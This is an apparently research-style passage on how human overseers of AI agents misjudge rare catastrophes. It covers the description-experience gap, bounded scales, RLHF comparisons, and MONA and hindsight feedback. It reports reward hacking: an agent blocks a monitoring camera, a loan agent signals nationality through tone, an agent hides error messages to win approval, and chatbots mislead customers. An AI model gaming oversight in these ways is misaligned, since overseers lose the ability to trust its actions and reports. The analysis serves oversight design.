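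On average, the share of people choosing as if they underweighted the rare outcome was 9.7 percentage points higher after sampling than after a description. Of the 33 data sets that allowed this comparison, 21 showed a gap in the expected direction. A second measure, which counts how many choices prospect theory predicts correctly, gave a difference of 13.4 points. Both differences are much smaller than the 36-point average in the 2004 experiment, so that experiment's table illustrates the gap well but overstates its usual size.

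The kind of choice affected the gap more than anything else Wulff and colleagues examined. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky. When both were risky, it was about 7.5 points on the prospect theory measure and nearly zero on the other measure, perhaps because each option had its own unlikely outcome and the errors cancelled. An overseer deciding whether to approve a migration or leave things as they are has one risky option and one nearly certain one, so the larger gap seems the better guide. The gap may be smaller for an overseer comparing two risky migration plans.

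In choices between a risky and a certain option, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. This suggests that the laboratory figures understate the problem for a 1-in-2,000 failure, although the trend was measured at probabilities of several per cent, which are too high to give an estimate of the gap at 1 in 2,000. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference. The gap shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems. It was larger for losses than for gains on the prospect theory measure, but not on the simpler one.

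### Too little weight or too few cases

Researchers agree that people who learn from samples often act as if rare outcomes hardly matter, but they disagree about why. Some think people see the rare outcome about as often as its probability implies, then give it too little weight. Others think people give fair weight to what they saw, but their samples mostly lacked the rare outcome.

The small size of people's samples favours the second view. Wulff and colleagues found that when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. People who sampled also tended to pick the option with the higher average in the draws they had seen, doing so in 89% of cases when an outcome was missing from their sample and 66% when none was. People who read descriptions of the options picked the one with the higher expected value only 55% of the time.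 Averaging the draws is a sensible way to use a sample, but it can lead people to the wrong choice even if they don't distort probabilities.

An experiment at the University of Nottingham tried to separate the possible causes. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, used virtual decks of cards in which each colour stood for a sum of money. Everyone knew both possible payoffs. What varied between the five groups was how people learned the proportions of the two colours:

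- One group read the percentages.
- Another turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and kept a record of the cards on screen.
- A third did the same without the record, and so had to rely on memory.
- A fourth had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which left the odds uncertain in their minds.
- The last group had the record too, but turned over only 18 cards.

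Participants then chose repeatedly between the gamble and various sure sums until the researchers found the sum they valued the same as the gamble. That sum is closer to an approval score than a single choice between two gambles is, because it is an amount.

Cubitt and colleagues compared the groups' choices directly and found a gap of about the usual size. The only cause that had a significant effect by itself was seeing the rare card less often than its share of the deck would imply.

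They also estimated the weights behind the choices, using a model that allowed for people valuing money in different ways. The 2020 discussion paper, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, gives the median weights. For an outcome with a true probability of 2.5%, or one card in 40, they were as follows (the weight of the worse payoff is one minus the listed weight of the better one):

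| How people learned the odds | Weight of a 2.5% chance of the better payoff | Weight of a 2.5% chance of the worse payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Saw the whole deck, with a record | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Saw the whole deck, with a record, but did not know it was whole | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| Saw the whole deck, without a record | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Saw 18 cards, without the rare one | 1.2% | 0.1% |

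In seven of the eight cases where people had either read the odds or seen the whole deck, they gave the rare outcome more weight than its probability warranted. The exception is the rare gain without a record, where the weight is not reliably different from 2.5%. On this evidence, people do not neglect rare events that they experience at the true rate and, if anything, give them too much weight.

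The bottom row is the most worrying because these people knew both payoffs, yet after 18 cards without the worse one, they valued the gamble almost as if that payoff could not happen. A firm that tells its overseer "this could destroy the database" and then shows a clean record should not assume that the overseer will still give the warning enough weight.

Sampling may not be the full explanation, for two reasons. First, the experiment had about 40 participants in each of its five groups (198 in total), so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group without a record did differ from the group that read the percentages by slightly more than the average gap in the literature, though not significantly. Second, the same comparison was significant for the rarest gain in the model-based analysis, which suggests that memory, or people's doubts about their memory, may also play a part.

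Wulff and colleagues have stronger evidence for a further cause. The gap remained across 3,681 choices in which people had happened to see the outcomes at nearly the true rates, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough such choices to examine separately. Experiments that deliberately reduced or removed the sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times, still found an average gap of 14.8 points, though some of their methods introduced other problems. The order of the draws probably explains less than the 2004 experiment suggested. Recent draws counted for more only when people chose when to stop, and Wulff and colleagues suspect that people stop once they have seen something that decides their choice.

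Both sets of findings could be right if people overweight rare outcomes they have seen at the right rate, but less than when someone states the odds. The Nottingham weights mostly fit that pattern. For example, a 2.5% chance of the better payoff had a weight of 9.6% when it was described and 4.1% when people had seen the whole deck and had a record of it. Earlier estimates are mixed. Of the 32 published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported that people underweight experienced rare events and 17 reported that people overweight them, though three of those 17 found less overweighting than when the events were described.

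For a 1-in-2,000 failure, missing cases seem to matter more than the details of weighting, because hardly any overseer will have a sample with the right proportion of failures. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. If rare outcomes are missing from the sample, the firm could tell the overseer the probability, or let the overseer draw from a simulation that includes failures at the right rate, and keep the results on screen. An overseer who then saw failures in proportion would account for them, and might give them too much weight.

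If people also give too little weight to rare outcomes they have seen, showing the overseer more cases would not be enough. It would be safer to ask the overseer for the probability and the size of the loss separately and have a program multiply them, so that the overseer's weighting does not affect the score. This also guards against the tendency to overweight rare outcomes when reading descriptions of them, but it works only if both numbers are roughly right.

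### What feedback does to a described risk

Most overseers will have both a stated failure rate and their own experience. A firm may tell an overseer that 1 migration in 2,000 fails, and the overseer then approves migrations every day and sees them succeed.

Experiments that combine description and experience suggest that experience soon has the stronger influence. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* contrasts two results. In the first, Kahneman and Tversky, who devised prospect theory, asked people to choose once between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, and 80% took the sure loss. Because the two options have the same expected value, this is a clear sign that people overweighted the rare loss, at odds fairly close to the migration's.

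In the later experiment, people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and from the sixth round they saw what each option would have paid. The share choosing the risk rose from 49% before any feedback to 65% after five rounds of it. Erev says they acted as if they believed that "it won't happen to me". Because people were almost evenly split at the start, the experiment is better evidence that feedback increases risk-taking than that it reverses an initial fear. Still, the odds had not changed, and people began to discount them after very little feedback.

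Erev again attributes this to small samples. People may have seen many outcomes, but they seem to base each choice on a few past cases that resemble the present one. Most samples of 13 or fewer cases will not include a 1-in-20 event. For a 1-in-2,000 event, this holds for samples of up to 1,385 cases, so even an overseer with an excellent memory would usually recall no example of it.

An overseer who has just seen a disaster may be less cautious at first than some time later. In repeated choices between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, people were least likely to respond sensibly to the rare outcome about three rounds after it occurred, and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds after. After a rare loss, they were therefore most likely to return to the gamble while the loss was still fresh, and most careful some time later. After a rare gain, their interest in the gamble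 dipped and then grew. Erev's explanation is that people look for past occasions when the same sequence of results had just occurred. There are few such occasions after a rare event, so people rely on an even smaller sample than usual.

That result came from people pressing unmarked buttons. After a real failure, a firm investigates, somebody may lose their job, and the next migration probably runs under new rules. Any of these could easily outweigh a habit of looking for patterns, so an assessor should not count on an overseer relaxing three approvals after a disaster.

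### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

An overseer's estimate of how likely a failure is can mislead an assessor who is checking whether the overseer neglects rare failures. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) show why in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. Their participants chose 120 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. From the 41st round, they also estimated the chance that the 20-point loss would appear in the next round.

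On average, people put the chance above 15%, but they chose the gamble more than half the time. An earlier experiment with the same gamble had found average estimates of about 25%. At 25%, the expected loss was 5 points from gambling and 3 from playing safe, so people's choices looked inconsistent with their own beliefs.

Szollosi and colleagues argue that most of these people acted consistently with a belief that the losses followed a pattern and that they could tell when the next one was due. Someone who believes this gambles when a loss seems unlikely and plays safe when one seems near. Since losses are uncommon, this person gambles most of the time. The same belief makes their estimates swing from one round to the next, and averaging such unstable estimates can easily give a figure that is too high.

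An overseer may well reason the same way. They might estimate that 1 in 500 migrations fails, four times the true rate, but still approve the one in front of them because nothing about it looks wrong. This is sometimes legitimate, because a competent engineer can often tell a dangerous migration from a routine one, whereas nobody could predict the buttons. But overseers who wrongly believe they can tell will give the same answers as those who can.

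In two of the experiments, some participants made no choices and earned money only for accurate estimates. Their estimates were closer to the true 15% than those of people who also had to choose. That is modest support for having someone estimate the risk who does not also decide on the action, although the payment and the absence of choices changed together, so either could explain the improvement. (Taleb objects more generally that findings of overestimation confuse an event's probability with its payoff.)

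### Differences in probability and size that people barely register

Stating the odds makes people take a rare outcome seriously, but they still don't weight it in proportion to its probability. In the Nottingham experiment, people who read the percentages gave a 2.5% chance of the better payoff a weight of 9.6% and a 10% chance a weight of 18.6%, so quadrupling the probability did not quite double the weight.

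This flatness is a serious problem for the migration, which is worth doing at a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 but not at 1 in 2,000. An overseer who reads either figure may register only that a disaster is possible. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, which makes the migration worth about $6,000. If the overseer gives that failure six times its proper weight, roughly as the Nottingham participants did with a described 2.5% chance of the worse payoff, the expected loss will seem to be $24,000 instead of $4,000, and the overseer will turn the job down.

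Windfalls lead to the opposite mistake. A research project that costs $100,000 and has a 1-in-2,000 chance of yielding $60 million loses $70,000 on average. An overseer who gives the chance four times its proper weight will expect a net gain of $20,000 and approve the project. Nobody has shown that these multiples hold at such low probabilities, and they could be larger or smaller.

People respond weakly to stated odds even when human extinction is at stake. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 783 people to divide $100 million between three projects, each of which would reduce the chance of a different disaster ending humanity. The aim was to survive all three disasters. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so raising one of them from 4% to 9% can be better than raising another from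 40% to 80%.

Participants responded fairly well to how much the money would achieve. In a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the results, this factor had about 80% of the influence on participants' allocations that it had on the best ones. The existing chance of survival had only about 27% of the influence it should have had, so participants spread their money too evenly. This shows that people can read a probability, understand the task, and still make too little use of the number. But the 27% does not measure how overseers respond to small risks, because the disasters were not rare and the multiplication made the problem unusually unintuitive.

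Elga and colleagues' disasters were all equally bad, so their results don't show whether people respond enough to the size of a loss. The closest evidence on that comes from the Nottingham data. Suppose a sum of x dollars feels worth x^a to someone. If the exponent a is 1, a loss 4,000 times as large feels 4,000 times as bad. If a is lower, it feels less than 4,000 times as bad.

The failed migration costs $40 million, which is 4,000 times the $10,000 saving. With an exponent of 0.8, it would feel only about 760 times as important as the saving. At a known failure rate of 1 in 2,000, the overseer would then approve the migration despite judging the probability correctly. The same would happen at any exponent below about 0.92. The research project's $60 million yield is 600 times its cost, and an overseer with an exponent below about 0.83 would reject it even though it is a good project.

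Cubitt and colleagues estimated an exponent for each participant. The medians of the five groups were all between 0.98 and 1.10, so a typical participant's response was almost proportional to the size of the payoff. But in every group, at least a quarter of the participants had exponents of 0.84 or below, low enough that they would approve the migration. These payoffs were gains of up to £16, and people's feelings are probably less proportional to the amount at $40 million. However, many people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which would make them more reluctant to approve.

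If a record contains no failures, its average does not depend on how large a failure would be. An overseer who judges by the average of 500 successful migrations will therefore arrive at the same value whether a failure would cost $400 or $40 million.

### Predictions for an overseer

Together, these results give an assessor a rough forecast of which way an overseer will err:

| What the overseer has to go on | A rare catastrophe, such as the failed migration | A rare windfall, such as the successful project | How good the evidence is |
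|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has mentioned the rare outcome | Ignores it and approves | Ignores it and rejects | Indirect: people who never drew a rare outcome acted as if it could not happen |
| A description with the odds | Gives it too much weight and rejects some worthwhile actions | Gives it too much weight and approves some poor long shots | Good for probabilities of a few per cent, thin below 1 in 1,000 |
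| A long run of cases without it | Approves, even after reading the odds | Loses interest and rejects | Good for simple gambles |
| A recent case | Hard to predict; may relax briefly and then become more careful | Hard to predict; interest may dip and then grow | Mixed, and furthest from real working conditions |

The top two rows are likely to lead overseers who read only proposals to approve too much. Someone who proposes a research project will talk about the windfall, because it is the reason for doing the project, but someone who proposes a migration has no such reason to mention the catastrophe. These overseers will therefore tend to overweight the windfalls and miss the catastrophes. For actions that overseers judge repeatedly, the third row matters more, and they will probably approve too many migrations and too few research projects.

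The assessor should treat these predictions as a forecast to check, because none of the experiments asked anyone to supervise an AI agent. Participants mostly played for small sums of their own, and the gambles they learned about had no real-world context. Nearly all the gambles had just two or three possible outcomes of fixed size. A real overseer can read the agent's plan, ask how the backup works, and notice that the agent is about to delete it. That knowledge may matter far more than how the overseer weights probabilities. The gambles also didn't include heavy-tailed losses, where an overseer has to guess the size of the loss as well as its probability.

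People who approve an agent's permission requests all day are in much the same position as the participants in the feedback experiments. They approve a request, nothing bad happens, and the next one appears. Erev's results suggest that they will approve more readily as the day goes on. One way to test this is to have overseers judge requests with the same stated risk early and late in a long run of successes. If they approve more of the later ones without having learned anything new about the risk, the successes have probably changed how much weight they give it. This is a better test than measuring the share of all requests they approve, because most requests are harmless and a careful overseer would approve nearly all of them too.

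All of these results come from human participants, so an overseer that is a language model needs its own test. Several of the proposed causes may not apply to it. A model can read a record of 2,000 past migrations at once without stopping after 15, and it does not have to remember draws that are still in its context. It could still average the record and treat a failure missing from it as impossible. The 2004 design is easy to adapt. The assessor describes a gamble to the model in a sentence with the odds, presents the same gamble in a separate session as a list of outcomes in the right proportions, and compares the two scores. Repeating the comparison with the rare outcome left out of the list would show whether the model, like the people who turned over 18 cards, stops accounting for a loss it knows is possible.

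## Working out when approval will leave rare outcomes out

An overseer who gives a rare failure too little weight will still reject some bad actions, because a severe enough failure can outweigh the benefit even when underweighted. Whether the error changes the decision depends on how far the action is from breaking even.

### How much neglect it takes to change a decision

Suppose an action brings a benefit b unless it fails, and that it fails with probability p at a cost of L. Let w be the weight the overseer gives the failure as a multiple of the weight it deserves. A w of 1 is correct, 0 means that the overseer ignores the failure, and 6 means that they act as if it were six times as likely. The overseer approves when

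wpL < (1 − wp)b

which is the same as w < b/(p(L + b)). When a failure costs far more than the action saves, this critical weight is roughly the benefit divided by the expected loss.

The migration breaks even at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,000, half the true rate, so approval is wrong whenever the failure gets less than half its proper weight.

The overseer approves the research project, with cost c and yield Y, when wpY > c. The cost is $100,000 and the expected yield pY is $300,000, so the overseer approves only if w is above one third. An overseer who gave both rare outcomes 40% of their proper weight would correctly approve the project but misjudge the migration.

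The multiple w can also describe an error about size. If α is 1.2, picturing the median failure instead of the average one is equivalent to using a w of about 0.3, which is too low for the migration and slightly too low for the project.

The critical weight changes a great deal with the true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Migration's expected value | The overseer approves if w is below |
|---|---|---|
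| 1 in 200 | −$190,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 4,000 | about zero | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$6,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +$9,600 | 25 |

Partial neglect mostly affects decisions where a mistake loses fairly little. An overseer with a given w approves only if the expected loss is below about b/w, so a wrong approval loses at most b(1/w − 1) on average. For an action that saves $10,000, that limit is $10,000 if w is 0.5 and $90,000 if w is 0.1. If w is zero, there is no limit. Overweighting a catastrophe loses at most the benefit the overseer turns down, and overweighting a windfall wastes at most what is spent on the attempt. For a single decision, ignoring the rare outcome entirely is therefore the error to worry about most, though an overseer who exaggerates every risk could lose more in total by rejecting thousands of routine jobs.

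An overseer may also forget a rare outcome in only some reviews. An agent that repeatedly proposes the same migration learns from its average score. If the overseer remembers the failure in 40% of reviews and scores the migration at −$10,000, but forgets it in the other 60% and scores it at +$10,000, the average is +$2,000 and the agent learns to migrate. To prevent this, the overseer has to remember the failure in more than half of reviews. For the agent to learn to choose the project, the overseer has to remember the windfall in a little over a third of reviews if it gives dollar amounts, or in more than half if it only answers yes or no.

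### Scores that lose the tail even when beliefs are right

An overseer can know the probability and the cost of a failure exactly and still give the agent a score that leaves it out.

Approval can leave rare outcomes out when people rate outcomes on a bounded scale. Suppose the scale runs from −10 to 10, and 10 stands for a gain of $10,000. A successful migration gets 10. A failed one should get −40,000 but gets −10, because the scale stops there. The average is 0.9995 × 10 − 0.0005 × 10 = 9.99, so a migration that loses money on average gets almost the highest possible score. The scale would have to extend to about −20,000 for the average to be negative.

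The order of the steps matters here. If the overseer first works out the expected value in dollars and only then puts it on the scale, the migration gets −10, which is correct. The research project shows the same thing in reverse. It scores −9.9 if the overseer rates each outcome and then averages, and 10 if they average first. (Averaging first still loses information at the ends of the scale, where an action with an expected loss of $10 million gets the same −10 as the migration.)

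Comparisons lose the tail in another way. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two responses and the developer trains a model to predict a score from their choices. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that option A beats option B with probability

e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

where u is the score. Suppose an overseer looks at one sampled outcome of migrating and one of doing nothing, and picks the better. Migrating wins 99.95% of the time, which makes its score higher by ln(0.9995/0.0005), or about 7.6. The figure would be the same if a failure cost $400.

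Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the model does not receive as input. Whether a particular migration happened to fail would count. They show that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank options by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Adding a third option to the migration example, which moves only archived files and saves $4,000 without risk, gives this ranking:

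| Option | Expected value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Full migration | −$10,000 | 99.95% |
| Archived files only | +$4,000 | 50% |
| Do nothing | $0 | 0.03% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an invented example in which a college-advice chatbot learns to say little about a grant for poorer students, because most users are well off and would rather read something else. The grant matters enormously to a minority, but each person's choice counts once, however much is at stake, so the worst option ranks first.

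They also prove that if people give each outcome a number and the model learns to predict it by least-squares regression, the model's scores converge to the expected value. This is a good reason to collect numbers instead of comparisons, although the numbers must have no lower limit and the sample must be large enough to include failures. They propose learning a range of possible scores for each option and marking down options with a wide range. This worked well when two groups of raters had conflicting instructions. A failure that reverses 1 comparison in 2,000 would be much harder to notice because it would look like a rater's mistake.

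Newer methods that skip the score and train directly on comparisons have the same problem. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) observes that these methods maximize the expected result of a comparison and ignore how the results are distributed, and it proposes penalizing risk. But a method trained only on which option won each comparison still cannot learn that one of the losing options cost $40 million.

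Overseers can still compare actions. One who compares the expected value of migrating with that of doing nothing will prefer doing nothing every time, and the learned scores will rank the two actions correctly. The overseer and the training method therefore need to use the same definition of a preference. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) illustrates two definitions with a vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out of a randomly chosen one. Depending on the definition, people favour either the trip that ended best or the one with the best decisions. A firm should tell its overseers which of these it wants them to favour.

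The third way to leave out rare outcomes is to judge runs one at a time. Each migration will almost certainly succeed, but over 10,000 runs the chance of at least one failure is above 99%. The most likely number of failures is five, which would cost $200 million at the average cost per failure, against savings of $100 million. Separate judgments can account for this if each one includes the small risk, because the expected value of 10,000 runs is 10,000 times that of one. But an overseer who rounds 1 in 2,000 down to zero makes the same mistake 10,000 times. Asking about the whole batch makes the failures hard to overlook. It also makes windfalls easier to notice, since 600 research projects have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

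Larger batches don't solve the problem of size. If failure costs follow a power law with α = 1.2, the median total for five failures is about $90 million, while the average is $200 million, because a single enormous failure supplies much of the average. An overseer who pictures a typical batch could still conclude that migrating is worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. But small steps can make a rare failure harder to see. If the firm divides the migration into 20 steps with equal risk, each has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of failure, which is even easier to round down to zero. Dividing the migration reduces the tail risk only if it also limits the damage each step can do.

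### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained under MONA behaves optimally if the approval for each action equals the expected future reward of an optimal agent after that action. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results concern expected values, so they still hold for a heavy tail with a finite average, but approval that accurate is hard to obtain.

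They describe six ways of constructing it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Their ordering concerns reward hacking, and accuracy about rare outcomes does not follow the same order:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | A catastrophe that has never happened | A windfall that nobody foresees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Counts only if they think of it, and then only as a risk of their own work | Gets no credit |
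| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Counts only if they think of it, but can include the agent's mistakes | Gets no credit, though a plan they can follow but not carry out does |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | More likely to count, because more people can think of it | Gets credit if the predictor sees what the overseer missed |
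| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | Counts if the simulator includes it and it comes up in a run | Counts only if the overseer has the skill to bring it about |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Counts if the simulator includes it and it comes up in a run | Counts if the simulator is accurate enough |
| Plays out the task in the real world, as in ordinary reinforcement learning | Counts only after it has happened | Counts only after it has happened |

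For predictions, the limit is what people think of. For simulated and real runs, the limit is the number of runs.

AlphaGo's Move 37 illustrates the right-hand column. The move looked like a blunder, so an expert would have given it a low score whether they imagined themselves or AlphaGo playing on. A stronger Go program, used as the predictor, might have recognized that it was good. An expert who took over after the move in a practice game might well have failed to exploit it, but AlphaGo could have won enough practice games to show that it was good. Such tests are possible because a computer can simulate Go exactly. The research project can't be tested this way, because a simulator that contained the $60 million discovery would make the project unnecessary.

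Farquhar and colleagues think it is often right to use the overseer's prediction of how useful an action will be, and they do so in their main experiments. For the migration, this has a clear advantage over asking overseers to imagine doing the job themselves. A careful engineer who imagines migrating the data will never imagine deleting the backup, because they wouldn't do it, but the agent might delete it.

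Stronger predictors create a different problem, because they may predict the wrong thing. In an example from the paper, traders in a prediction market notice that an agent is cheating and correctly forecast that it will earn a high reward, so the overseer approves the cheating. Something similar could happen with the tail. If the market pays out on a score that cannot fall below −10, good traders will price the migration at 9.99.

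A simulator is more useful for studying rare outcomes if the overseer triggers them deliberately. The firm can corrupt the simulated data, disable the simulated backup and measure the damage. This gives an estimate of L without thousands of runs. The overseer must still estimate p some other way, because the runs no longer contain failures at their natural rate.

### What the experiments with MONA tested

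Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that contains errors. Their test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box there. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

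The researchers calculated exact approval from an agent that does the task as intended, then added random errors from a bell curve with a mean of zero. In one case the errors had a standard deviation of 0.9, nearly as large as the reward for a box. The agent did the task more reliably when the approval was more accurate. When the agent also learned from rewards a few steps ahead, they could find a setting where it performed well without cheating, even with large errors.

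This is encouraging about ordinary mistakes but doesn't test the effect of neglecting rare, extreme outcomes. With two boxes, an episode's total score always lies between about −0.5 and 2, so no result can be thousands of times worse than usual. The errors were also as likely to be too high as too low, but an overseer who forgets the failed migration overrates migrating by about $20,000 every time, and those errors don't cancel over many migrations. The other two environments have the same limitation, since nearly all their rewards lie between −1 and 1.

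A relevant test would be easy to build. The grid could include a shortcut that saves the agent a little time but has a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing a loss 4,000 times as large as the saving, and the experimenters could leave that loss out of the approval. I expect the agent would take the shortcut, since nothing in its reward would discourage it.

Another experiment tested an alternative to predicting outcomes, which is to let events run and observe the results. In the Loan Application environment, a language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that using nationality would improve the score. When they based approval on an overseer model's rating of the rewritten text, MONA prevented cheating. They then had a fixed copy of the model decide from the rewritten text and used that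 decision's score as the approval. The agent learned to hint at nationality through tone, writing more negatively about applicants from the group it was rewarded for rejecting.

Basing approval on the results of a trial run can reveal a failure that no overseer thought of, but it can also bring back the reward hacking that MONA is designed to prevent. A single trial run would almost never reveal a 1-in-2,000 failure, so the firm would risk reward hacking for very little benefit.

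Heath's best run with learned approval is weak evidence that such approval is safe. It had 0% cheating, against 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 11.9% intended behaviour, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once.

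The design would also leave out the tail. Heath's approval is the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating, so it can never go below −1, however much harm an action might do. The output of a learned overseer of this kind can reflect the likelihood of a bad outcome but not its severity. Heath suggests a relevant future test, with simulated trading agents that earn small, steady profits while hiding their exposure to rare, ruinous losses.

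### Feedback after an outcome, real or simulated

Overseers can also misjudge an action because they see too little of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A person who sees no error has to guess whether the installation worked. If they guess that it did, training rewards the agent for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that such feedback trains the agent to do whatever looks best given what the person believes about the parts they cannot see. They define overestimation error as the amount by which a run looks better than it is.

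In the migration, the overseer might not see the condition of the backup. An overseer who assumes that the backup works will overestimate the value of only one run in 2,000, but by about $40 million, so the average overestimate is about $20,000 a run.

Showing the overseer what happened seems the natural cure. In RLHS, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model simulates what would follow from the agent's advice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the result. The simulation does not take in what the agent told the user, so the agent gains nothing by painting a rosy picture. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the method with shopping chatbots that could see the features of each product when customers could not. In the human study, 200 people used a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback:

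| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of customers with regrets | 64% | 23% |

Customers liked both chatbots equally at first, but the one trained on immediate feedback had often told them that a product met their needs when it didn't. Hindsight clearly helps with a common, moderate harm that people discover soon after the decision.

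It would help much less with the migration. No purchase in the shop can ruin a customer. The benefit measure gives −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. Liang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee also assumes that rewards lie within a fixed range, and its margin of error grows in proportion to the width of that range. If future rewards count for 1% less with each step, keeping the same margin over a range 4,000 times as wide takes about 825 more steps of hindsight.

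Sampling can also hide the failure. A simulation that reproduced the migration's risks perfectly would show the evaluator a success 99.95% of the time, and a language model that writes a plausible outcome may leave the failure out. In addition, Liang and colleagues collected their training data as comparisons between pairs of interactions. Even with unlimited accurate simulation, these comparisons would teach the agent how often migrating turns out better, but not how bad a failure is.

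Farquhar and colleagues separately object that hindsight addresses cheating within a single step, such as telling customers what they want to hear, but makes cheating over several steps more likely, as in the loan experiment. For very capable systems, they would keep foresight and improve the overseer by other means. Hindsight looks better when an agent gives short, self-contained advice and its mistakes are frequent and limited. If one step can cause a catastrophe, neither method works unless somebody has thought to include that catastrophe in the forecast or the simulation.

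### Where approval does better than outcomes

Unlike scoring by results, scoring by approval lets an overseer act on a danger before it has ever caused harm. For example, an engineer who learns that the agent has permission to delete the backup can lower the score of the first migration.

The overseer's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, any estimate above 1 in 4,000 leads to the right decision, provided the overseer has the cost right. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the overseer can overestimate it by a factor of nearly 2.5 and still correctly approve. Someone who has tested the backup and knows how often data becomes corrupted might be able to estimate the rate that accurately, but someone with only a clean record of 1,000 migrations could not.

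This advantage depends on the overseer understanding how the rare outcome could come about. Engineers have seen backups fail elsewhere, so they can recognize the danger in a new plan. Nobody could have used past experience in this way to recognize the strength of Move 37. Learning from results works better for a surprise like that, provided that trying the action takes little effort and does little harm, and that the measure of success is sound, as in Go.

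### A checklist for assessors

Approval will probably give a rare outcome too little weight if:

- The overseer reports the most likely result, or pictures a typical failure or success instead of an average one.
- The overseer rates each outcome on a bounded scale before averaging.
- The agent learns from comparisons between sampled outcomes.
- The overseer relies on real or simulated runs, and there are fewer than about three times 1/p of them (6,000 for a 1-in-2,000 event).
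- The overseer judges single runs or small steps, and nobody adds up the risk across all of them.
- The agent writes the proposal, and the overseer cannot check the safeguards it mentions or notice those it leaves out.
- The overseer remembers a catastrophe in fewer than half of the reviews, or a windfall in fewer than a third, for actions like the two examples.

It will probably give a rare outcome too much weight if:

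- The overseer has just read a description of the outcome with a very small probability attached, and has no experience of the usual result.
- Any mention of a catastrophe earns the lowest score, whether its probability is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million.
- A small sample happens to contain the event. One failure in 100 runs suggests a rate 20 times the true one.
- The firm stages failures in a simulator, and the overseer forgets that they come up far more often there than in real use.
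- The overseer takes the blame for failures but gets no credit for savings.

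## Asking overseers about rare outcomes directly

An overseer who gives an action one overall score has to think of the rare outcomes, judge how likely and how large each one is, and combine the results. If the score is wrong, nobody can tell which of these judgments went astray. Tail-focused elicitation asks for them separately, in five steps:

1. List the ways the action could turn out extremely badly or extremely well, before giving any score.
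2. Estimate the probability and the size of each outcome separately.
3. Describe the size with several figures, including extreme ones, and fit a tail to them.
4. Choose a format for small probabilities that does not dictate the answer.
5. Add the chance that the analysis itself is wrong.

Each step can also go wrong, usually by making a rare outcome seem more important than it is.

### Listing extreme outcomes first

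The worst mistake in a single decision is to ignore a possible catastrophe entirely, so the procedure starts by getting the overseer to think of it. The best-known way is the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Klein (2007) argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* that projects fail partly because people with doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. Collins describes Klein's steps in *The premortem*. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone writes down reasons alone, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded every reason.

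The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that people only came up with about 30% more reasons, and nobody assessed whether the extra ones were any good.

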